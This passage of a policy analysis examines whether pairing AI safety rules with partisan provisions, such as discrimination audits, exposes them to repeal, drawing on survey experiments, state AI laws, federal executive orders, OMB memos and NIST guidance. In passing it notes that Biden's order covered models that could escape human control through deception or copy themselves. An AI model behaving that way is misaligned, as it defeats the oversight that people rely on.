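| Kafka and colleagues | A neutral issue and an ideological solution | The importance of the issue | Liberals and conservatives moved apart |
| Bonomi | An economic argument and a moral stance | The economic policy alone | Disagreement hurt, agreement did not help |
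| Marshall and colleagues | A climate policy and one other item | The pair as a unit | No gain, and losses from two kinds of item |
| Bergquist and colleagues | Several climate, economic and social policies | Which of two packages was better | Many items helped |

The two climate experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because the word "social" has different meanings in them. The minimum wage and affordable housing are closer to what Marshall and colleagues called redistribution than to a contracting rule based on race and gender. So the loss of conservative support from social justice items doesn't contradict the popularity of a higher minimum wage. The results do conflict on economic items, which had no measurable effect in one experiment and added 12 points in the other.

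The way the researchers asked the question could explain much of that. Someone who opposes all climate policy but has to choose between two climate packages may well pick the one with a jobs guarantee, because it at least offers something of value. The guarantee would then do well in the experiment even though the person still opposes climate policy. In the other experiment, the same person could answer "strongly oppose" with or without the guarantee. Asking people to choose between packages is a good way to find out which version of a law they prefer, but it is less useful for finding out whether they want the law at all.

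The economic items also differed. Marshall and colleagues averaged four of them, including a tax increase and monthly cash payments, so an unpopular item could have canceled out a popular one. Timing may have mattered too. Bergquist and colleagues ran their main experiment in summer 2019, a few months after Democrats introduced the Green New Deal, a resolution combining climate policy with economic and social programs. By 2021, more people may have come to see such combinations as Democratic.

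Support among the people who might elect the next government is more useful for predicting repeal than average support. Adding free college to a climate package made the package more popular overall but less popular with Republicans. A Democratic Congress might reasonably include free college to help pass the law, but a later Republican Congress would then have more reason to repeal it. Something similar could happen to an AI law if supporters added items that were popular nationally but unpopular with one party.

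### When neutral institutions become partisan

Spillover can also reach institutions that belong to neither party. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2020), in *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs*, measured how much people disliked the other party in the summer of 2019. In April 2020 they asked the same people about the response to COVID-19. Half of the questionnaires, chosen at random, asked about President Trump's response, and the rest asked about "the United States'" response.

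Democrats with little hostility toward Republicans distinguished the country's response to COVID-19 from Trump's, rating them 2.42 and 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 4. The most hostile Democrats rated both about equally low, at 1.16 and 1.05. Republicans showed the same pattern in reverse, and the most hostile ones rated both responses at about 3.1. Druckman and colleagues had measured hostility before the pandemic, so opinions about COVID-19 could not have caused that hostility. Hostile and less hostile people may still differ in other ways that affect their answers.

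If a president creates a government body to test AI models, strong partisans may judge it by their opinion of that president, even if its work is purely technical.

People also make assumptions about positions they haven't seen. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Recognizing political belief patterns fuels deeper animosity among voters*, participants read about imaginary citizens who each held four political opinions. Consistent liberals and conservatives who recognized the other side's pattern expected to disagree with that citizen about student debt relief and a ceasefire in Gaza, without knowing the citizen's position on either. People without a consistent ideology did not expect this. A strongly conservative reader who sees several liberal provisions in an AI bill might similarly assume that the section on testing is liberal.

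Coppock and Green (2022) found in a series of experiments that changing a person's view on one issue need not change their views on related issues. This was true even of political elites and of people whose opinions normally fit together closely. The result is compatible with Bonomi's, because Bonomi changed what people knew about the speaker without changing their views on abortion.

Coppock and Green also suggest that politicians' positions are nevertheless so consistent because others may be more likely to criticize them for inconsistency. This matters because politicians, not survey participants, repeal laws. A senator could privately think testing is useful and still vote to repeal it rather than defend part of the other party's law. The vote would look like spillover, but the senator's opinion of testing would not have changed.

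### Opinion on AI

In November 2025, two years after Biden's order, the Pew Research Center reported that Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI but differed in their views on regulation. This suggests that solution aversion had not strongly affected concern about AI by then, since we would expect it to make Republicans less worried as Democrats proposed rules.

This is evidence against a large effect, but it isn't conclusive. Without the partisan fight over regulation, Republicans might have been more worried than Democrats. Concern about AI also includes worries about jobs, privacy and children's safety, so the two parties could be equally concerned overall but differ in their worries about the most capable models.

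Surveys of local officials have found party gaps on individual AI policies. These results help identify which provisions are partisan on their own. They can't show whether an unpopular provision makes officials think less of the others, because that requires comparing answers about the same provision when it is packaged with the unpopular one and when it isn't.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a disliked provision lowers support for an AI safety measure in the same bill. A good experiment would ask one group about a bill that requires only pre-release testing, and a second about a bill that also requires audits for racial bias. A third group would see the two requirements in separate bills from the same sponsor, and a fourth would see them in separate bills from different sponsors. Asking everyone about the testing requirement as well as the whole bill would show whether disliking the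 audits lowers people's opinion of testing itself or only of the bill. Comparing the last two groups would show whether separate bills are enough to protect support for testing, or whether the bills also need different sponsors.

Researchers would also need to ask about repeal. In the trade and climate experiments, participants judged whether to adopt a policy, usually moments after they first read about it. A new government has to decide what to do with a law that may have been in force for years and that companies and agencies may have adapted to. A new experiment could let participants keep the whole law, delete only the audits or repeal everything. If many chose full repeal even though they supported testing and could have kept it, that would be much more direct evidence that packaging puts safety provisions at risk.

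## How state AI bills became party-line votes

State legislatures offer a check on the survey experiments because their members vote on real bills. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied state AI policy from 2019 to 2022, before either party had a settled position on AI. They surveyed legislators and followed five bills through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. Only one passed on a strict party-line vote, and comparing it with the other four gives some idea of what divides the parties.

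### What legislators thought in early 2022

In December 2021 Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators. Replies came from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent.

The two parties mostly agreed that AI was a problem. In a survey, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over one saying they would not be too difficult to address. Sixty-five percent of all respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, and 45 percent supported a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, the survey's closest item to a safety provision. Neither result differed significantly by party.

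Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about what the government should do. Among Democrats, 67 percent favored formal regulation, compared with only 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight or self-regulation by industry. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive of building up the government's own AI expertise, which a public testing program would need. The gap varied across particular uses of AI. Fifty-one percent of Democrats thought the risks of police AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans, but the parties had almost identical views on self-driving cars.

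The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, even a real gap of 15 points would often not be statistically significant, so the survey is better evidence for the large disagreements than for the agreement. Legislators who answer an email about AI policy may also be unusually interested in the subject.

### Five bills in three states

Jacobson and colleagues identify four "partisan triggers," features of a bill that can divide the parties: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who speaks for and against the bill, and which policy subsystem it falls into. A policy subsystem is the established network of officials, lobbyists and habitual arguments around a subject such as policing or insurance. A new issue like AI could belong to several subsystems, so sponsors can present a bill as part of whichever subject is least contentious,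 which the researchers call "subsystem shopping." This is roughly the reverse of bundling by association, because the sponsor tries to separate the bill from causes that would lose it votes.

Idaho's 2019 bill originally required proof that the software courts use to help make pretrial release decisions was free of bias. Supporters told a House committee that such software could bring racial bias into bail decisions, but one representative denied this. Mark Manweiler, speaking for the state's criminal defense attorneys, objected that the existing bail system was already unfair because it depended on money, and that the bill would delay reform over "a theoretical potential problem." Some also doubted that anyone could provide the required proof.

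The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then changed the argument, saying the main concern was that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave each factor. An ACLU representative helped by describing a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, which made the bill look less like a criminal justice measure and more like a general check on government software. The bill narrowly got out of committee. Legislators removed the bias requirement and then unanimously passed the rest, which opened all documents about the software to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

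Idaho only partly fits the pattern of cutting a partisan item so that the rest of a bill could pass, though it often looks like the clearest example. Republicans dominated the legislature, so the early dispute was largely within one party. The defense attorneys who objected wanted bail reform, which is not a typically conservative demand. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds, also played a central part in drafting the bill, and its members lose business when courts release defendants without bail.

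A 2019 Illinois law required employers to notify job candidates and get their consent before using AI to review interview videos. It passed with support from both parties, and two representatives of the Chamber of Commerce registered in favor. In 2021 legislators amended it to require employers that relied solely on AI to decide who got an in-person interview to report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires to the state. The amendment had no enforcement mechanism, and a Republican supporter described it as "dipping our toe in the water." Even so, a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it, and some legislators thought reporting alone was too much to ask of small businesses.

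Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the earlier agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus." Democrats may have accepted the consent rule as a first step, and Republicans to avoid stricter rules. If so, a light disclosure rule could lose one party's support as soon as the other tries to strengthen it, even if nobody adds anything about race.

A 2021 Colorado bill required insurers to test their use of AI for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for drastic changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote.

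A year later Colorado legislators passed a bill that paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools and set up a working group to develop permanent policy. Six academics supported the bill, and a representative of the state's police chiefs favored a pause. The only two witnesses who opposed it were from a security industry association and the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Republicans split, and some who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for this one.

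| Bill | What it required | Place of discrimination in the debate | Republican votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to documents on bail software | Central at first, then dropped | All in favor |
| Illinois, 2019 | Consent to AI review of job interviews | Minor | Broadly in favor |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race | Central | A small group opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Testing and reporting by insurers | Central | Opposed |
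| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on buying facial recognition | One concern among several | Divided |

Republicans may have reacted to the focus on racial discrimination, or they may have been protecting private employers and insurers, since the Idaho and facial recognition bills mainly restricted government agencies. Both explanations fit the votes better than strictness does. The facial recognition bill was the strictest of the five and still won Republican votes, while the insurance bill only had insurers test and report on themselves. It is unclear from these five bills which explanation is right, because the two that lost Republican votes over discrimination also put new duties on private businesses.

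The sample also excludes bills that failed, including any that failed because they were too partisan. All five bills predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, after which AI developers lobbied state legislatures much more heavily.

### Colorado rewrites its AI law

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to enact a comprehensive AI law. According to Alston & Bird (2026), it covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in important decisions about education, jobs, lending, health care, housing and insurance. Developers of these systems and businesses using them had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which a system disfavors people because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The law also required disclosures to the public and regulators.

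Colorado officials were trying to change the law well before the federal government attacked it. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it despite "reservations," according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and then urged legislators for two years to revise it. They failed to agree on amendments in the 2025 session. They did postpone the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, which also mentions significant industry criticism.

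On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, making six constitutional claims. Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the suit, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, both by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Harmeet Dhillon, head of the department's civil rights division, accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology." Brett Shumate, head of the civil division, also complained of "ideological bias" but cited the need to remove barriers to innovation as well.

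Colorado's attorney general, the Democrat Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines, because legislators might soon replace the law. The judge then shielded companies from penalties until after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

In May 2026 the legislature passed the replacement, SB 26-189. The House vote was 57 to 6, according to PPC Land (2026). Democrats held 43 of the 65 seats, so at least 14 Republicans voted for it. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)). It also drops bias audits and the diversity exemption that the Justice Department had challenged (Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026)). It keeps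 rules on transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights when automated tools materially influence a decision about them.

Idaho legislators had made much the same trade seven years earlier, giving up the rule on bias to win broad support for disclosure. In Colorado, though, Democrats controlled the government throughout, so the party that passed the law also revised it. Polis's doubts and the business opposition also came before the lawsuit. The lawsuit may have helped end the stalemate, since legislators agreed within weeks of it after failing the year before, but they were also running out of time before June 30.

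The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October while the attorney general wrote detailed rules. Removing the most partisan part of the law evidently did not satisfy everyone who had to follow it. Technology companies, banks and other businesses were already asking for changes to the rules, partly because they would have little time to comply (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*).

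### Frontier laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address the risk that frontier models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack that kills many people. Neither contains rules on discrimination. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws, and a later one in Illinois, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In effect, developers must publish a plan for managing severe risks and report serious incidents to the state.

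Neither state has had anything like Colorado's two years of delay and retreat. We would expect this if discrimination rules made AI laws vulnerable, but the laws also differ greatly in whom they burden. Colorado's 2024 law could apply to a bank, a hospital or a landlord. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Most of these companies had already published some kind of safety plan, so complying required relatively little of them.

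This difference alone could account for much of the contrast. In the 2022 survey, Republican legislators placed far more importance than Democrats on listening to private companies, and Jacobson and colleagues found that businesses using AI could encourage Republicans to resist rules that threatened the businesses' practices. A law that worries thousands of local employers will probably meet more resistance than one that worries a few large technology companies, whether or not it mentions race. Colorado's rewrite is some evidence against this, because it passed easily even though, according to Alston & Bird, it lacks the old law's exemption for small businesses that use AI. However, the new law's duties are much lighter.

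The frontier AI laws in California and New York also provide little evidence about durability, because Democrats control both states and neither law has been through a change of governing party.

Republicans wrote Texas's AI law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. An early draft resembled Colorado's law, with a duty of care for developers and users of high-risk systems, but its Republican sponsor dropped that approach after businesses objected. The final act prohibits developing or using an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but a difference in outcomes between groups isn't enough to prove intent.

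Texas Republicans were therefore willing to put a discrimination rule in an AI law. They left out liability for unintentional discrimination, which the Justice Department also objected to in Colorado. The partisan dispute seems to be about that liability rather than about discrimination rules in general. But a rule that covers only intentional discrimination is also much cheaper to comply with, because companies don't have to audit their systems for unequal results, so the less partisan rule was again the cheaper one. The act has no testing or reporting duties for frontier models, so we can't tell from it whether Texas Republicans would have accepted them.

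### The executive order against state AI laws

Trump issued Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, five months after the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that these laws create a patchwork of 50 sets of rules, increasingly require companies to build "ideological bias" into models, and sometimes regulate conduct in other states.

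The order mentions only one state law, Colorado's. Trump warned that the law's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results." The order does not mention California's SB 53 or catastrophic risk, and Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act when Trump issued the order.

The instructions to federal agencies cover much more than discrimination. The attorney general had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money. The list had to include, at a minimum, laws that make models alter truthful outputs, as the administration said Colorado's does, and laws that may unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose or report information. California's and New York's frontier AI laws work mainly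 by compelling disclosure, so they could easily fall into the second category.

Trump also told advisers to draft a federal bill overriding state laws that conflict with the order's policy. The bill was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centers and the state government's own use of AI. The order did not list frontier safety among these exemptions, although the advisers could add other topics.

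The order therefore criticizes discrimination law and frontier-safety law differently, but it does not protect frontier-safety law. It tells the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models, which could replace state disclosure rules. The bipartisan House draft of June 2026 takes a similar approach. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and that its three-year preemption would cover state laws "targeting the development of AI models." That wording would expose California's frontier law to preemption more than a law about how employers use AI, but the federal government would take over part of the California law's purpose. The order proposes no federal replacement for Colorado's rule on discrimination.

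In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement, which the order had called for, on AI systems that companies distort for ideological reasons. The FTC (2026) used Colorado's law as its example and argued that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. Colorado's legislature had already repealed the provision at issue, as Stateline noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). The consultant Noah Kenney told Stateline that the statement's real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption."

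### A Republican safety bill in Utah

If the administration's main objection to state AI laws were their liberal content, it should have tolerated a Republican's frontier-safety bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and former Google employee, introduced one in January 2026. His bill, HB 286, would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and would have protected employees who reported safety concerns. It used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as California's law (PPC Land (2026)) and capped penalties at $1 million. PYMNTS reports that a committee approved it unanimously.

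On February 12 the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it considered "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda (*Opposition to Utah HB 286*, 2026). Fiefia told NPR that nobody had explained what this meant (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). The bill's Senate sponsor, also a Republican, told KUER (2026) that the White House had raised national security concerns, but did not describe them. Soon afterward the House majority leader moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026).

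The White House's opposition to the bill puzzled some conservatives. A *Washington Examiner* article, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), argued that the bill created no new agency, left technical design to companies and gave private lawyers no new grounds to sue.

HB 286 had no discrimination rule and no Democratic sponsor, and it burdened only a few companies. It also included child protection, which Trump's order had said a federal law should leave to the states. The White House memo opposing the bill is therefore strong evidence that partisan content was not the administration's only objection to state AI laws, and perhaps not its main one. Lobbying by AI developers or a general dislike of state regulation would explain the memo better. Opposition to Democratic AI laws may also have carried over to HB 286, which resembled the RAISE Act, but the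 memo doesn't mention those laws.

In August 2026 the Justice Department then supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law banning AI tools that generate fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). This step is even harder to explain by opposition to diversity policies, because the law has nothing to do with racial or sexual discrimination in automated decisions. A judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). Because xAI brought both this case and the Colorado one, the choice of which laws to challenge may partly reflect the company's priorities rather than the government's.

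| State measure | Rule on discrimination | Main burden | Federal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Prevent it, even if unintentional | Developers and businesses in many sectors | Criticized by name in the order, then challenged in court |
| Texas, 2025 | No intentional discrimination | Developers, businesses and state agencies | Not named in the order |
| California SB 53, 2025 | None | The largest AI developers | Not named, but the order targets some disclosure rules |
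| Utah HB 286, 2026 (not enacted) | None | The largest AI developers | White House memo opposing it |
| Minnesota, 2026 | None | Companies offering tools for fake nude images | Justice Department supported xAI's lawsuit |

Tyler Thompson, a technology lawyer in Denver, told Stateline that he expected the pressure over Colorado's law to push states toward narrower subjects on which the parties agree, such as sexual deepfakes and children's safety. Bills on these subjects do seem easier to pass in state legislatures. But the administration opposed the Minnesota ban and the Utah bill even though both dealt with such subjects. Leaving out partisan items may win a safety bill Republican votes in a statehouse without making the White House more willing to accept it.

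## The 2023 US executive order on AI and its revocation

Executive Order 14110 mixed safety provisions with partisan items far more thoroughly than any of these state laws. Trump revoked the whole order at once, but officials then reviewed the agencies' work under it piece by piece. Their choices about what to keep and delete are better evidence of their objections than the revocation is.

### What the order contained

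Biden's order takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers eight policy areas.

| Policy area | Examples of what Biden told agencies to do |
|---|---|
| Safety and security | Collect reports on powerful models, write testing guidelines, study weapons risks |
| Innovation and competition | Speed up visas for AI experts, help small businesses |
| Workers | Write principles for employers on job losses, pay and monitoring |
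| Equity and civil rights | Issue guidance on AI in hiring, tenant screening and public benefits |
| Consumers, patients and students | Consider using existing powers against fraud and discrimination |
| Privacy | Use technical tools that protect personal data |
| The government's own AI | Follow minimum risk practices, hire specialists |
| Leadership abroad | Work toward an international framework for AI risks |

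The section on safety and security makes up about a quarter of the text. Civil rights take up about three pages, immigration two and workers one.

The order's main safety provision required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models." These were large general-purpose models that could help non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), how they protected those weights, and how the model performed in red-teaming.

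Until Commerce wrote a more precise definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold that California and the Utah bill later used. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. Such a cluster would take about 12 days at full capacity to perform 10²⁶ operations.

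The reporting duty did not require a license or let the government block a release. The order's definition of red-teaming mentions discriminatory outputs, but until NIST published testing guidelines, companies had to report any tests they had run on a narrower set of subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence events, and models copying themselves.

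NIST had to write those guidelines and create benchmarks for dangerous abilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Energy Department had to build tools to test whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

The partisan items were mostly instructions to write guidance or reports. The Labor Department, for example, had to explain how federal contractors should avoid discrimination when using AI to hire people. Biden also asked for faster visa processing and continued work to modernize the H-1B program for skilled workers. Republicans disagree about H-1B visas with each other as well as with Democrats.

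Some of these items were hard to separate from the technical ones. Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to build NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and told officials to take steps toward making suitable parts mandatory. The framework lists managing harmful bias as one feature of trustworthy AI, so a rule based on it could have covered bias too. The order also relied on Biden's earlier orders on racial equity and policing, and it gave the head of the White House Gender Policy Council a say in planning how to recruit AI specialists.

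The reporting duty depended on very little of this. Trump could have kept it by leaving one subsection and a few definitions in force.

### What opponents said

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order because it "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, called NIST's AI safety standards "woke" and attacked them as a plan to control speech. He thereby extended a complaint about the order's social aims to the agency that wrote its technical tests. His criticism had some basis, because NIST's framework discusses fairness and bias.

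Critics could also object to the reporting duty on grounds unrelated to ideology. Its threshold was based on computing power, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because a huge model may be harmless while a smaller one trained on the right data is dangerous. Biden partly conceded this by setting a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. A fixed threshold also covers more companies every year as computing gets cheaper. The duty had no end date and applied however good a model's safeguards were. It would also have collected the leading companies' training plans and security measures in one department, giving foreign spies an obvious target.

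Opponents could also find signs of stricter rules to come. Biden asked for recommendations on regulating the training and release of models that might help people make weapons, including requirements for safety evaluations. Given this request and the plan for mandatory infrastructure guidelines, a company could reasonably see the reporting duty as the first stage of a licensing system.

The legal objection was at least as serious. Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that helps the government secure supplies for national defense. It lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and collect information about industry. But AI models were not in short supply. The order's stated purpose was to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI," wording that extends a law about supply to cover safety. On that reading, a president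 could demand test results from the maker of almost any product the military might use, including cars, drugs and ordinary software.

In 2022 the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* that agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide questions of major economic and political importance. Congress had debated AI regulation at length without imposing a reporting duty. Most of the Defense Production Act was also due to expire in September 2025, so even a president who supported the order's reporting duty would soon have needed Congress's help to keep it.

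Defenders of the order had reasonable answers. The Act does allow the government to collect information for national defense, and a model that could help someone build a biological weapon clearly bears on defense. Biden asked only for information, and probably no model released by October 2023 had crossed the threshold. No court settled the argument before Trump revoked the order.

All of these objections about burden and authority would also have applied to an order that contained only the reporting duty, so removing the civil rights section would not have answered them.

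### The revocation

Executive Order 14110, Biden's AI order, was the 59th of 78 items revoked by Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). More than a dozen of the others concerned race, gender or sexual orientation, including the racial equity order that the AI order had relied on. The list also included the orders on policing and the Gender Policy Council.

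Twelve items on the list only set out who would run an agency, such as the Department of Agriculture, if its top post became vacant. Biden had signed all of them in his last weeks in office. It is hard to see an ideological objection to them, which suggests that some of the reversals were routine.

Revoking the AI order took one signature and some paperwork. One provision, on foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services, had relied on emergency powers, so in March 2025 Trump reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House under the emergency-powers laws, in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

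The review of agencies' work that Trump ordered three days later, in Executive Order 14179, was slower and more selective. According to the Federal Register text, three senior advisers led it, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American "global AI dominance." Until they had done so, agencies were to grant whatever exemptions the law allowed.

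Trump's complaint about "ideological bias" appears in the opening of Order 14179 but not in this test. An official applying the test literally would have asked whether a measure slowed American AI down. By that standard, a reporting duty would have been at greater risk than a voluntary guide to testing, regardless of what either contained about race.

### What happened to each part

The Commerce Department began collecting reports under the Defense Production Act in early 2024, and in September it proposed a rule that would have made them quarterly. It never finalized the rule, which was still pending when Trump took office.

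Finishing the rule might not have saved it. Commerce could have repealed it through notice and comment, and Congress could probably have overturned it under the Congressional Review Act, because the department would have issued it so late in Biden's term. The Act would then have barred Commerce from issuing a similar rule without a new law. By leaving the rule unfinished, Biden's officials accidentally left later administrations free to issue a similar one.

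One of the order's immigration items, an H-1B rule that had nothing to do with safety, outlasted the order's main safety provision. The Department of Homeland Security completed the rule in December 2024, and it took effect three days before the revocation. It survived largely because officials had finished it and because it rested on immigration law, a firmer legal basis than Biden's order.

NIST's guidelines were voluntary, and it continued this kind of work under Trump, though the Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. In November 2026 NIST was seeking comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring "uplift," the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system. "SI" stands for "super intelligence," which the agency now uses in place of "artificial intelligence" in some documents.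 The order had asked for similar work on evaluating abilities that could cause harm.

Biden's order also led to a national security memorandum in October 2024, which directed the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, set rules for military and intelligence uses and presented them partly as a way to uphold human rights. Trump did not include the memorandum in the 78 items he revoked. Instead, he gave the national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. The administration evidently could treat a security document, even one that mentioned human rights, more carefully than the rest of Biden's AI policy.

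It gave the civil rights guidance no such consideration. Order 14148 directed every agency to stop implementing "unlawful and radical DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The Labor Department's April 2024 guidance for federal contractors on AI in hiring was based mainly on a 1965 order that barred contractors from discriminating by race or sex. Trump revoked that order on his second day in office, so the guidance would have lost its main basis even if Biden had never included it in an order about AI.

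### The rules for agencies' own AI

Two Office of Management and Budget memos on how federal agencies should use AI offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The Biden administration issued M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2024. The Trump administration replaced it in 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Both memos set minimum practices for AI that could seriously affect people, such as a system that helps decide who gets benefits.

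The Biden memo had nine practices for AI that affected either safety or rights, plus six more for AI that affected rights. The Trump memo merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI," with seven practices.

| Practice | Biden memo, 2024 | Trump memo, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Written assessment of risks and benefits | Required | Required |
| Review by someone who did not build the system | Separate requirement | Part of the written assessment |
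| Monitoring after launch | Required, with human review at least once a year | Required, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Staff training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Human review for people who appeal a decision | Required for AI affecting rights, where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Checking whether accuracy differs between demographic groups | Required for AI affecting rights | No specific requirement |
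| Telling people when AI led to a decision against them | Required for AI affecting rights | No specific requirement |
| Letting people choose a human instead | Required for AI affecting rights, where practicable | Only in pilot programs, when possible |

Trump's officials kept nearly all of the technical practices, some in almost identical words. For example, both memos advise agencies that can't see a vendor's code to test the system by querying it and observing its answers. Agencies must still stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, also found similar elements in the two memos but described the new one as more flexible and more dependent on each agency's choices.

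OMB's new memo dropped most of the equity provisions. The old memo directed agencies to reduce disparities that "decrease equity" and to consult underserved communities. The new one calls only for feedback from users and the public, though it still directs agencies to consider civil rights and to plan for reducing harms "such as unlawful discrimination." OMB therefore continued to rely on existing discrimination law but removed the extra duty to look for unequal results, much as Texas legislators did in their AI law.

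Partisanship doesn't explain every cut. OMB seems to have removed practices that looked like paperwork as well as those that looked like diversity policy. Requirements to tell people that a computer helped deny their benefits, or to let them ask for a human, have no obvious connection to diversity policy, but they do take agencies time and money. In the White House (2025) announcement of the new policies, federal technology official Greg Barbaccia blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for slow adoption of AI.

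Two other facts make the survival of testing less impressive. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036, so OMB needed some guidance in place. Trump had signed an order on trustworthy government AI in December 2020, which the new memo cites repeatedly, so officials could keep the testing requirement and present it as Trump's own policy.

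The memos also apply only to agencies. An administration that wants its own software to work has good reason to test it, so the memos are weak evidence of whether it would make private companies do the same.

### Editing the NIST framework

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Order 14179 had called for. The plan directed NIST to revise its risk framework and remove "references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change," the trade publication FedScoop reported.

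Officials named the subjects they disliked in the NIST framework and left the rest, though they could have asked NIST to withdraw the whole framework, which Biden's order had listed beside his racial equity policies. This is the clearest evidence that they could separate partisan items from technical ones. The framework's basis in the National AI Initiative Act may have helped it survive, but that law did not protect any particular wording.

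Georgetown University's CSET, a technology policy center, pointed out that the framework never specifically mentions misinformation. Whoever drafted the instruction may have been reacting to the framework's reputation more than to its text. If so, its association with Biden's other policies affected how officials saw it, but they chose to edit it rather than repeal it.

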